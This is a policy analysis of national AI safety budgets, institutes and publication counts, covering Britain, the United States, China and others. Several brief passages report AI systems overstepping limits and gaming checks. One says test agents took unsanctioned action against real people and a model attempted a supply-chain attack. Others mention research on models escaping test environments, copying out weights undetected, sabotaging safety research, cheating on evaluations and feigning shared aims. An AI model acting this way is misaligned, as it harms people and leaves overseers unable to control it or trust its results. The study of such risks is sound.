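The Alignment Project's funders include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI safety institute. UKRI and ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, also contribute British public money, but the totals for those two agencies may already include it. If Britain reports the project's whole £27 million and Australia reports its own contribution, the Australian money is counted twice.

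The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, so a count by recipient would credit some of Britain's spending to the countries where the researchers work.

Only the government's own contribution is evidence of its concern, not the £5.6 million from OpenAI, which may have allowed the government to spend less than it otherwise would have. However, nearly all of the project's money goes to alignment, whereas an institute's general budget also covers work on misuse and security. When it announced the grants, the government warned that without progress in alignment, powerful models could act in ways that are difficult to anticipate or control. Few spending announcements address loss of control so directly. But ministers also presented the project as a way to build trust so that people would adopt AI faster, and this motive could also explain the grants.

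The AI Security Institute offers up to £1 million per grant. The project received more than 800 applications, and fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but with so many applicants, a shortage of researchers is a less convincing explanation for low government spending on alignment.

### The claim that the United States spends least

The best-known comparison of these budgets is the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). The Center, an American advocacy group, wanted Congress to give the US institute more money. It added up what each government had announced and found the United States last, with at most $10 million, behind Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore.

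The totals covered different periods. The American $10 million was for one year, while Canada's C$50 million was for five. Canada's funding comes to about $7 million a year, less than the American amount. The Singaporean grant also comes to about $7 million a year if it lasts five years. The Center acknowledged this and wrote that even on a yearly basis American funding was "middling at best", which is a much weaker claim than saying it ranked last.

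The EU's rank depends on how long the AI Office's initial €46.5 million was meant to last. Nobody had specified this, so the Center assumed five years and said so in a note. At the September 2024 exchange rate, the sum was worth about $52 million, or $10.3 million a year over five years, almost exactly the American figure. Over two years it would be $26 million a year, and over seven about $7 million. The EU therefore spends more than the United States only if the money lasts less than about five years and two months. An initial budget for setting up an office could well have been for a shorter period than the Center assumed, which would have strengthened its case.

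The comparison also covers only the institutes. NIST had $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025, including its institute's share, and the NSF and the Pentagon had their own programmes. Counting this other spending would raise the American total by an unknown but possibly large amount. Other governments also fund research outside their institutes, so leaving it out does not necessarily make the United States look worse by comparison.

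British funding is still larger than American funding under any plausible choice of period or exchange rate. DSIT's £60 million a year is worth more than five times the $15 million, including the loan, that IFP estimates for CAISI. The Center also compared the institutes' funding with private investment in AI, which makes the American contribution look even smaller.

### Budgets after the alarms of 2026

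In 2026 governments had new reasons to reconsider their spending on AI safety. Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks by themselves. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September warned publicly of human extinction. A government that became more afraid of AI during the year might increase that spending in its next budget.

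A few days before the budget of 28 October, the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Hürriyet Daily News connects the decision to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

The size of the annual increase depends on how many years the new money covers. Over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to £100 million. Over two years, it would double the annual budget to £120 million. Either budget would be well above the October 2025 plan, which kept the institute at £60 million a year until 2030. Because DSIT published that plan before the alarms, observers can compare the new spending with what the same government had intended, without guessing how another country would have behaved.

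The rest of the package makes the government's motive less clear. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the combined total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, almost six times the institute's increase. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the government's stated aims, which include spreading the benefits of AI and helping British AI companies grow, as well as protecting the country from threats. This was also the first autumn budget of a new Chancellor, John Healey, who may have had his own priorities.

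EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) finds that £415 million of the £621 million in itemised allocations is for security programmes, including £70 million for a national vulnerability centre and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. The government is also putting £100 million into a biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources. Including the companies' share would bring the laboratory's total to as much as £300 million, three times the government's own contribution.

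The government said the spending was needed to withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". These threats come mainly from misuse, so the increase is good evidence that ministers had become more worried about AI as a security problem, but weaker evidence that they feared losing control of it.

IFP points out that the US administration prepared its $27 million request for CAISI before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, so the request cannot be a response to them. AI was the only programme to gain money in NIST's budget submission, which cut quantum research by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million. NIST justified the increase mainly on the grounds of American dominance over foreign competitors, so the choice to fund AI over other research is weak evidence of concern about safety. Most of the new money, $11 million, was for rapid tests of models' performance, vulnerabilities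 and national security threats. The other $5 million was for research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that protects free speech and "American values".

Congress had its first chance to respond in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also supported a higher amount. The committee left the figure at $20 million, $7 million less than the administration had requested. An authorisation does not itself provide any money.

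The government responded to Mythos in ways that hardly appear in a budget. According to IFP, the White House set up a multi-agency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Such a law may need almost no public money.

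By early December, Congress had not settled the American budget for 2027. It was funding the government until 11 December through a continuing resolution, which generally keeps agencies at their previous funding level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST, more than the $854 million that the administration requested. That total also covers work in areas such as manufacturing and quantum physics, so it does not show whether senators want to spend more on AI safety.

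The lack of an enacted increase so far is therefore almost no evidence about American fears, because even a Congress that became seriously alarmed in September could hardly have completed a new budget by December. The lack of a higher figure in June is slightly stronger evidence, since the committee had a specific proposal in front of it, but its members expected to return to the amount later.

The amounts in the table for the EU, Canada, Singapore and India date from 2022 to 2024, so they cannot show how those governments responded to the events of 2026.

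The American budget request for fiscal 2028 will be a better test because officials can take the events of 2026 into account. According to Gates and Szakal's timetable, the request still had to pass through the Commerce Department and the White House after June of that year. IFP has urged the administration to request about $84 million for CAISI, three times what it requested for 2027.

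## What national AI safety institutes work on

Besides money, an AI safety institute needs specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire, a mandate that other departments respect, access to models before their release, and ministers who will protect it for several years. A government has little reason to secure all of these just to look responsible, so a working institute can be better evidence of concern than funding alone.

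The first difficulty is staffing. Kore and Dhawan note in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that leading AI companies pay far more than governments do, and that some institutes have tried joint appointments with universities and sabbaticals from industry. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that rigid promotion rules frustrate British staff, and that security clearance rules can exclude experts from classified discussions if they have not lived in Britain for long. A government that relaxes such rules for one small unit has to justify the exception to the rest of the civil service.

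Giving an institute a mandate takes influence away from other agencies, and ministers who promise to listen to it lose some freedom to ignore its advice. Access to unreleased models requires either the companies' goodwill or a law that forces them to cooperate. A government that tests dangerous models also accepts the risk of causing an incident itself. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

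Political protection is the hardest form of support to see in an institute's accounts. Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept the institute its Conservative predecessor had founded. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. His successor lasted three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. These leadership changes did not affect CAISI's appropriation.

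### Nine bodies compared

The British institute has over 100 technical staff and, according to Transformer, more than three times as many total staff as CAISI, its American counterpart. If technical staff make up a similar share of both, CAISI has about 30. Despite its small size, CAISI has expertise on loss of control, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

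Headcounts for the other bodies are harder to compare, and CFG's 2024 survey tracked key appointments instead. The American institute hired Christiano within 74 days of appointing its leadership. After 104 days, the EU AI Office still had neither a chief scientist nor a head of its safety unit.

| Government | Start | Place in government | Access to unreleased models | Power to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
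| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Science and technology department | Voluntary, from several leading companies | Advice only |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary, from several leading companies | Advice only |
| European Union | May 2024 | European Commission | Legal powers cover models on the EU market | Enforces the AI Act |
| Japan | February 2024 | Public IT promotion agency | Unclear | Advice only |
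| South Korea | November 2024 | State research institute | Unclear | Advice only |
| Singapore | June 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre | University centre with state backing | Unclear, though it has tested a leading model | Advice only |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department | Unclear | Advice only |
| India | January 2025 | Network of research institutions | Unclear | Advice only |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | Unclear | Advice only |

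The European Commission has by far the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand access to a general-purpose model, fine the company that provides it and have the model withdrawn from the market. CFG argues that because of these powers the Commission's AI Office is not really a safety institute. The Commission designed the office to apply the Act and gave it an institute's duties only later, when the international network of institutes was being set up. The powers are good evidence that Europeans wanted to regulate AI, an effort they began before chatbots became popular, but weaker evidence that they feared losing control of it.

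Britain's institute has influence but no legal powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI.

The United States shows that a government can act on AI risks while largely bypassing its safety institute, CAISI. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed the release of GPT-5.6, even though it wants American companies to lead. CAISI had only a peripheral part in these decisions. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to follow CAISI's advice. CAISI alone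 is therefore an incomplete measure of American concern, because it leaves out the strongest action the government took that year.

Some of the testing has also moved to other parts of the government. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director helps set the capability threshold and decides which models exceed it. Developers who take part then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The administration finished a wider voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).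 America's capacity to test models is therefore larger than CAISI's, though the publicly known part concerns cyberattacks.

### How much of the British work concerns loss of control

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 posts from February 2024 to late October 2026, each with a title and usually a one-line summary. These posts can serve as a rough sample of the institute's work. In the count below, a post concerns loss of control if its title or summary is about AI systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions, evade oversight, hide their abilities or copy themselves, or about ways to prevent this. Each post goes into one row, and its subject takes precedence over its format, so an announcement of alignment grants counts as loss of control. Undated posts are placed in the same period as the posts next to them on the list.

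| Subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | March to December 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, clear cases | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Loss of control, doubtful cases | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cyber capabilities and defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other misuse, and safeguards against it | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Testing methods and software | 8 | 4 | 5 |
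| General reports, partnerships and news | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 41 |

The clear cases include a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of closed test environments, and a test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The doubtful cases since March 2025 cover cheating in evaluations, what agents can learn about their test environment, secure testing environments (two posts), flattery by chatbots, whether AI systems admit to being AI, and misuse and loss of control together (one post). The earlier doubtful case is a set of interviews about automating AI research.

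Since March 2025, 16 of the 72 posts (22%) are clearly about loss of control, or 23 (32%) including doubtful cases. Without general reports and news, these shares rise to 28% and 40%.

The institute's own plans give a similar range. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, names six risk domains, and one of them, autonomous systems, is mainly about loss of control. The team for that domain breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds a test for each. Its self-replication benchmark has 50 tasks, and one of its tests checks whether a model can copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. Counting domains alone would put the share of work on loss of control at one sixth, but the agenda also covers remedies, and techUK (2025) lists alignment and control as one of its three priorities. The institute's more recent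 list of seven research areas includes alignment, control and autonomy, which would make the share three sevenths.

Between a fifth and two fifths of the British work probably concerns loss of control. If the money were divided the same way, that would be £12 million to £24 million of the £60 million a year. The true share could be lower, because posts leave out secret work. The agenda gives no details of the institute's research on biological and chemical risks, so the two posts on biology surely understate it. Posts also represent different amounts of work, from a few paragraphs about a partnership to a benchmark that took a team months to build.

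### The American work

CAISI has published too little for a similar table. Its tasks appear on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that carries the centre's newest name. There are six:

- helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards
- making agreements with developers and testing models for national security risks
- comparing American systems with those of adversaries
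- looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- coordinating with other agencies
- opposing burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards

None of the six mentions loss of control. The second directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which allows for other dangers but favours those that testers can already measure. The fourth mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but as something a foreign power may have planted.

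In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, none of which was loss of control. Two were about promoting the use of American AI at home and abroad, two were about security, and one was about tracking competition with China.

Seven of the centre's outputs from 2026 fit this pattern. Three are evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the last done jointly with the British institute. Three are agreements: one with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, one with the non-profit OpenMined, and one with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation in the federal government. The seventh is a study of how models cheat on agent evaluations. Under the rule used for the British posts, only this study could count as loss-of-control research, and it is a doubtful case. Loss-of-control research therefore accounts for at most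 one of the seven public American outputs, which is a very small sample.

The centre's private work may differ from what it has published. The company agreements provide for tests before release, and Christiano's team could use those tests to look for deception or attempts to escape oversight. Outsiders would not know, because in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. At the end of that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised the centre for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models and argued that its research helps American companies compete. He did not mention loss of control in his letter, although it would have been an obvious argument for more public testing.

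### Two changes of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kore and Dhawan report that the institute removed phrases about "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare" from its website, and changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience". They see this as a fundamental shift towards short-term security that leaves no room for the long-term effects of AI.

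The AI Security Institute kept loss of control in its plans, added people to work on it and published more about it, which suggests that the government was not retreating from the subject. One month later, *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named developers losing control of highly intelligent systems as one of the risks that the institute's technical work addresses. The institute's technical staff grew from more than 30 in May 2024 to more than 100. By early 2026 it was advertising for a researcher to model loss-of-control scenarios, including one in which a model working inside its developers' company only pretends to share their aims.

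Posts clearly about loss of control rose from 1 of 25 before the renaming to 16 of 72 after it. The early figure probably understates the work, because the institute was then publishing general tests that covered several dangers, including the abilities of autonomous agents. Even so, there is little sign of a retreat from work on loss of control. The share was already 23% in the rest of 2025, before the alarms of 2026, and 22% in 2026. Posts about cyberattacks became much more common only in 2026, a year after "Security" entered the name and around the time models became much better at such attacks.

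Kore and Dhawan's critics had a stronger case about bias, since the government explicitly excluded it. But no title or summary on the institute's list concerns bias, before or after February 2025, so the renaming ruled out possible work on it more than it ended existing work.

The American case is better evidence of a retreat. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year earlier, CFG had counted the institute among those that had voiced concern about humanity losing control of smarter-than-human AI. That concern is missing from the centre's later tasks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to fit its new instructions.

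The published tests changed too. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes jointly published results for two leading American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre's public evaluations in 2026 were of Chinese models that anyone could download. However, even under its old name, the institute had done little on loss of control. CFG described its 2024 research as deepfake detection, model security, best practices and standards. The United States gave up a stated concern and some public testing, but it is less clear that it gave up a substantial research programme on loss of control.

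The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that a presidential order in September told every department to replace "AI" with "SI". Apart from that substitution, the centre's opening tasks are word for word the same as on its older page, NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, so the new name is not evidence that Washington now takes smarter-than-human systems seriously.

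A plan to bring the centre's leaders closer to the president may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope for more prominence and money. The optimists will have been right if the centre starts publishing again and some of its results embarrass American companies.

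### Summits and imitation

A government may also found an institute because other governments have one. Many institutes started around the time of international meetings. Britain opened its institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one there. The EA Crux Project, an online reference work, lists the British announcement as one of the pressures that led the US government to act. Japan followed three months later. The Seoul summit of May 2024 launched an international network of institutes, and the EU AI Office began work that same month. Canada and South Korea opened their institutes in November 2024, when the network first met, in San Francisco. India announced its institute less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and at that summit Brazil announced one for environmental applications of AI.

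ChatGPT had alarmed many of the governments at about the same time, so these dates do not prove that the governments were only copying each other. Summits can explain the timing of an announcement better than the decision behind it, because a minister who has already decided to found an institute may wait a few weeks to announce it at a summit. But the network also attracted governments that wanted influence. CFG found that each hoped to shape international AI rules according to its own vision.

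Governments that founded AI safety institutes late may have been imitating their allies, so their decisions are weaker evidence of worry than those of early founders. Suppose a worried government has an 80% chance of founding an institute at any stage. An unworried one might have had a 20% chance before the Bletchley summit, when there were no institutes to imitate, and a 60% chance once a dozen allies had them. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.3. An analyst who starts with a 30% belief that a government is worried would raise it to 63% for an early founder, but only to 36% for a late one. Britain founded the first institute, but it was also hosting the summit and had prestige to gain.

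Governments had less incentive to support AI safety institutes after the Paris summit. The organisers reduced safety to a side event, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The network of institutes later dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia still announced a new institute in November 2025 and kept "safety" in its name. Britain hired more researchers and published more about loss of control than it had when the subject was popular at summits. Imitation is a poor explanation for Britain's expansion, because a government that was merely following fashion could have let its institute shrink.

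## Counting safety papers by country

Universities and companies write far more papers about AI safety than government institutes do, so an analyst comparing whole countries has to search the scientific literature, decide which papers are about safety, and find out where their authors worked. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the fullest figures of this kind in *AI safety*, a page of its Research Almanac.

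### From 280 million articles to a national total

The count starts with a database of more than 280 million articles that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) combines from five sources. The database covers only public research, so it leaves out classified military work and much of what companies do. ETO's *Documentation* describes how software then picks out the articles about AI. The software needs an English title or abstract, so it can include a Chinese journal article with an English abstract but not one written wholly in Chinese.

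To find safety articles, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Colleagues independently judged 256 of these again, and the two judgements agreed in 75% of cases. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules for guessing whether an article was safety research, mostly based on particular words or publication years. It applied the rules to these articles and 15,000 others, and trained a statistical model on the guesses. Because some rules may use the publication year, the model could link safety with recent papers and exaggerate how fast the field has grown.

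The staff used a definition that ETO's *How we define AI safety* calls "broad by design". It covers research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, bias, explanations of a system's decisions, alignment and the training of users. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise road signs in snow would count. But the definition excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work are less likely to qualify. A plan for research on controlling smarter-than-human systems could therefore fall outside it.

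ETO's Research Almanac counts a safety article once for every country where an author's institution is, according to its *Documentation*. A paper by two researchers in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one article to the American total and one to the Japanese. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses figures that divide the credit, so the United States would get two thirds of that paper and Japan one third. ETO's rule favours countries whose researchers often write papers with colleagues abroad. ETO's software is also designed to merge different names for the same organisation, such as Google and Google UK, so some papers from a company's British office may count as American.

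The weakest part of the country counts is the record of where authors worked. An article without that record stays in the world total but may not count for any country. Hung notes that OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources, lists institutions for only about 51% of AI publications. Counting only papers with a known institution, Hung puts China's share of AI publications at nearly 36% in 2025. ETO puts it at 25% for 2019 to 2024. China's growth explains some of the difference, and missing records probably explain much of the rest.

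### The ranking for 2019 to 2024

The table sets ETO's safety figures beside the growth of all AI research in the same database.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 48% |
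| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 212% |

China had come closer to the United States by 2024 than the six-year totals show. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, annual safety articles rose from about 1,500 in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024 in the United States, from about 460 to 2,100 in China, and from about 65 to 1,000 in India.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of AI research concerned with safety rose by about 23% in the United States, by 48% in Britain and by 112% in China. China's share rose fastest, but from a much lower level. Using shares accounts for the overall growth of AI research, which can by itself increase the amount of safety research.

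The American lead over China is about the same among influential papers as among safety papers overall. Among the top 10% of safety articles by citations in each year, 30% have an American author and 16% have a Chinese one.

Classification errors probably inflate China's count more than the American one. When ETO tested its model on articles that people had labelled, about 73% of the articles it marked as safety research were safety research, and it found about 80% of all the safety articles. The wrongly included and missed articles nearly cancel out in the world total, but they may not for a single country. The shares in the table imply a world total of about 56,000 safety articles, including about 15,000 counted by mistake. If such mistakes were equally common in every country's AI research, China would have about 3,800 of them, more than half of its safety articles, and the United States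 about 2,100. Without them, the American lead would be more than three to one instead of 1.75 to one.

In practice the mistakes probably cluster in subjects close to safety, which would make this effect smaller. But the overall error rate may be higher than ETO measured, because some of the articles its staff labelled came from conferences where safety papers are common. When safety papers are rarer, a larger share of the articles a model flags are false alarms.

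The broad definition favours the United States because it includes research on bias in AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a survey of that research, finds 389 papers with American authors, 79 with British authors and 60 with Chinese authors. An observer who cares only about loss of control should exclude bias research, which would narrow the gap in ETO's table because the American lead over China in that field is more than six to one.

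### Why the American share halved

ETO has published three editions of its safety figures, each covering six years.

| Years covered | Safety articles worldwide | US share | Chinese share | US share of highly cited articles | Chinese share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

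Based on the data, the apparent decline in American AI safety research across these editions is more likely due to problems with the records than to researchers leaving the field.

The world total grew by about 15,000 articles between ETO's first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, and its second, *Still a drop in the bucket*. The US total grew only from about 12,000 to 13,500, and the United States, China and Europe together account for at most 5,700 of the additional articles. The remaining 9,000 or more came from other countries or had no known institution. Other countries are very unlikely to have written that many, since even India has only 2,327 articles in the latest edition. Missing institution data is the most likely explanation, although ETO does not say so. Its change log lists no revision of the safety model or of the institution records between these two editions.

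ETO has explained more about the second fall. In October 2025 it replaced its records of authors' institutions, which added 3.5 million links between authors and countries and corrected many others. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* warns that some counts fell as a result. The same update removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and with it about 7% of all publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the third edition uses the new records.

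The American count then fell from about 13,500 to 11,829, even though the period had shifted to years with more papers. A 7% loss spread evenly would have left about 12,600, so the corrected institutions probably explain much of the fall.

The two leading countries stayed in the same order through all these changes, but the American lead shrank from more than three to one to 1.75 to one. Comparing two countries within one edition is reasonable, but differences in one country's count across editions mostly reflect ETO's record-keeping.

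### The specialisation index

A country with many AI researchers will publish many safety papers even if only a small share of them care about the subject. The specialisation index corrects for this by dividing a country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of the world's AI papers. An index of 1 means that safety makes up the same share of the country's AI research as of the world's.

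The safety share and the AI share have to come from the same database, edition and years. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a series from ETO's parent centre that covered AI papers in English and Chinese. Our World in Data (2026) describes the series as covering only papers with an English title or abstract. Dividing a new safety share by an old AI share would make China look less interested in safety than it is, because only the AI share would include papers in Chinese.

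The next table is based on ETO's AI totals for 2019 to 2024. The last column shows the same calculation for the most cited 10% of articles.

| Country | AI articles | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles | Specialisation index | Index for highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
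| China | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| India | 186,797 | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An American AI article is about three times as likely as a Chinese one to concern safety. Britain is only average, and its index is below 1 among highly cited articles, even though it has the best-funded safety institute and probably does more government work on loss of control than any other country in this comparison. The British government's unusual interest in the subject hardly shows in its universities' publications, at least up to 2024.

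The index is as unstable over time as the counts. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the American share of AI papers at 18% and the Chinese share at 25% for 2017 to 2022. Dividing each country's share of safety papers in the first edition by its share of AI papers gives an index of 2.2 for the United States and 0.5 for China. The later drop in the American index to 1.5 cannot reflect a real retreat from safety research, because within the latest edition safety makes up a growing share of American AI research.

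If missing institution data affects every country alike, it distorts the index less than the raw shares, because comparisons between countries stay the same. But the ten leading countries account for about 70% of AI articles and at most 56% of safety articles, which suggests that institution data is missing more often for safety papers. If so, every country's index in the table is somewhat too low.

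The data for China are also incomplete, because ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals and OpenAlex contains only 24% of the articles in China's core journals. The missing papers lower China's totals for both safety and AI, so their effect on the index depends on how many of them concern safety.

Suppose ETO's database contains only half of China's AI papers and is missing another 460,000. If 1.5% of the missing papers were about safety, the same proportion as in the Chinese papers already in the database, China would have about 13,500 safety articles and overtake the United States, but its specialisation index would rise only from 0.48 to 0.54. If none of them were about safety, the index would fall to 0.3. The index would reach 1 only if about 5.7% of them were about safety, a higher proportion than in American research. China's lower specialisation is therefore a much more reliable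 finding than its second place in the ranking.

### Counts at the leading conferences

ETO's second edition estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research, and the totals in the third edition imply about 3%. Counts at the main conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their best work, give higher figures for recent years.

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. Only work on advanced AI and misalignment counts as safety, while fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems belong to other classes.

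*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research treats racism, applies a similarly narrow definition to 69,290 papers from ten venues: the same three conferences, a fourth general AI conference, three on language technology and three on ethics. One language model selected possible safety papers, and a second removed those in which safety was only a side issue.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten venues |
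|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – |

The two counts agree closely, but they are not independent. About 60% of the 2025 papers in Silva's count come from the three conferences in the other count, and both counts used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Silva also labelled a sample with a model from another family. Where the two models disagreed, a human reader agreed with the study's labels in 73% of cases.

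ETO finds a smaller share of safety research than either conference count, even though its definition is much broader, mostly because the counts cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, slightly less than 1% of papers at the three conferences were safety papers, about half of ETO's figure for almost the same years. The conference share then rose about fourfold in two years, from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.1% in 2025. ETO's second edition stops before that rise, and its third includes only the first year of it.

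The denominators differ as well. ETO's 1.8 million AI articles include nearly 200,000 on medicine and many others that apply AI to practical tasks. The conferences mostly publish work on AI methods and reject most submissions. The share of their papers that are about safety can show what leading researchers find interesting, but a country may have thousands of AI researchers who never publish there.

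Neither conference count gives totals by country. Silva used only titles and abstracts, which do not name the authors' institutions. The three-conference team searched the full text of most safety papers, but only for links to listed safety organisations and funders. Someone could use the same texts to find each author's country. ETO's *Documentation* of its overlay for OpenAlex describes public safety labels for the articles in that database, so outsiders could also rebuild ETO's count with a different rule for sharing credit.

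Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts conference papers by country, but the count covers all of "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency. In 2024 the United States had 788 such papers at six conferences and China had 322. In 2025 the United States had 394, half as many as the year before, and China had 812.

The report calls this reversal consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications. But China already had that lead in earlier years, so the lead cannot explain why the order changed in 2025. The worldwide number of responsible AI papers also rose that year, from 1,278 to 1,521, so if the reversal reflects a real change in research, American researchers left the field while it was growing. A change in the way Stanford matched papers to countries seems at least as likely. Until someone explains the reversal, it is poor evidence that either country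 changed its priorities.

### How little concerns loss of control

Even the narrow definition includes much research only loosely connected to loss of control. The three-conference count sorts its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields. The table below groups eight of them, starting with those closest to loss of control.

| Subfields | Papers | Running total | Running share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
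| Scheming and deception (34), control (9), model organisms (5) | 48 | 48 | 2% |
| Scalable oversight (164), monitoring (53) | 217 | 265 | 11% |
| Alignment training (457), agent foundations (27) | 484 | 749 | 32% |
| Interpretability (657) | 657 | 1,406 | 60% |

The 48 papers in the first row are about AI systems that work against the people in charge of them. One topic is model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. Those 48 make up less than one in a thousand of the papers the conferences accepted.

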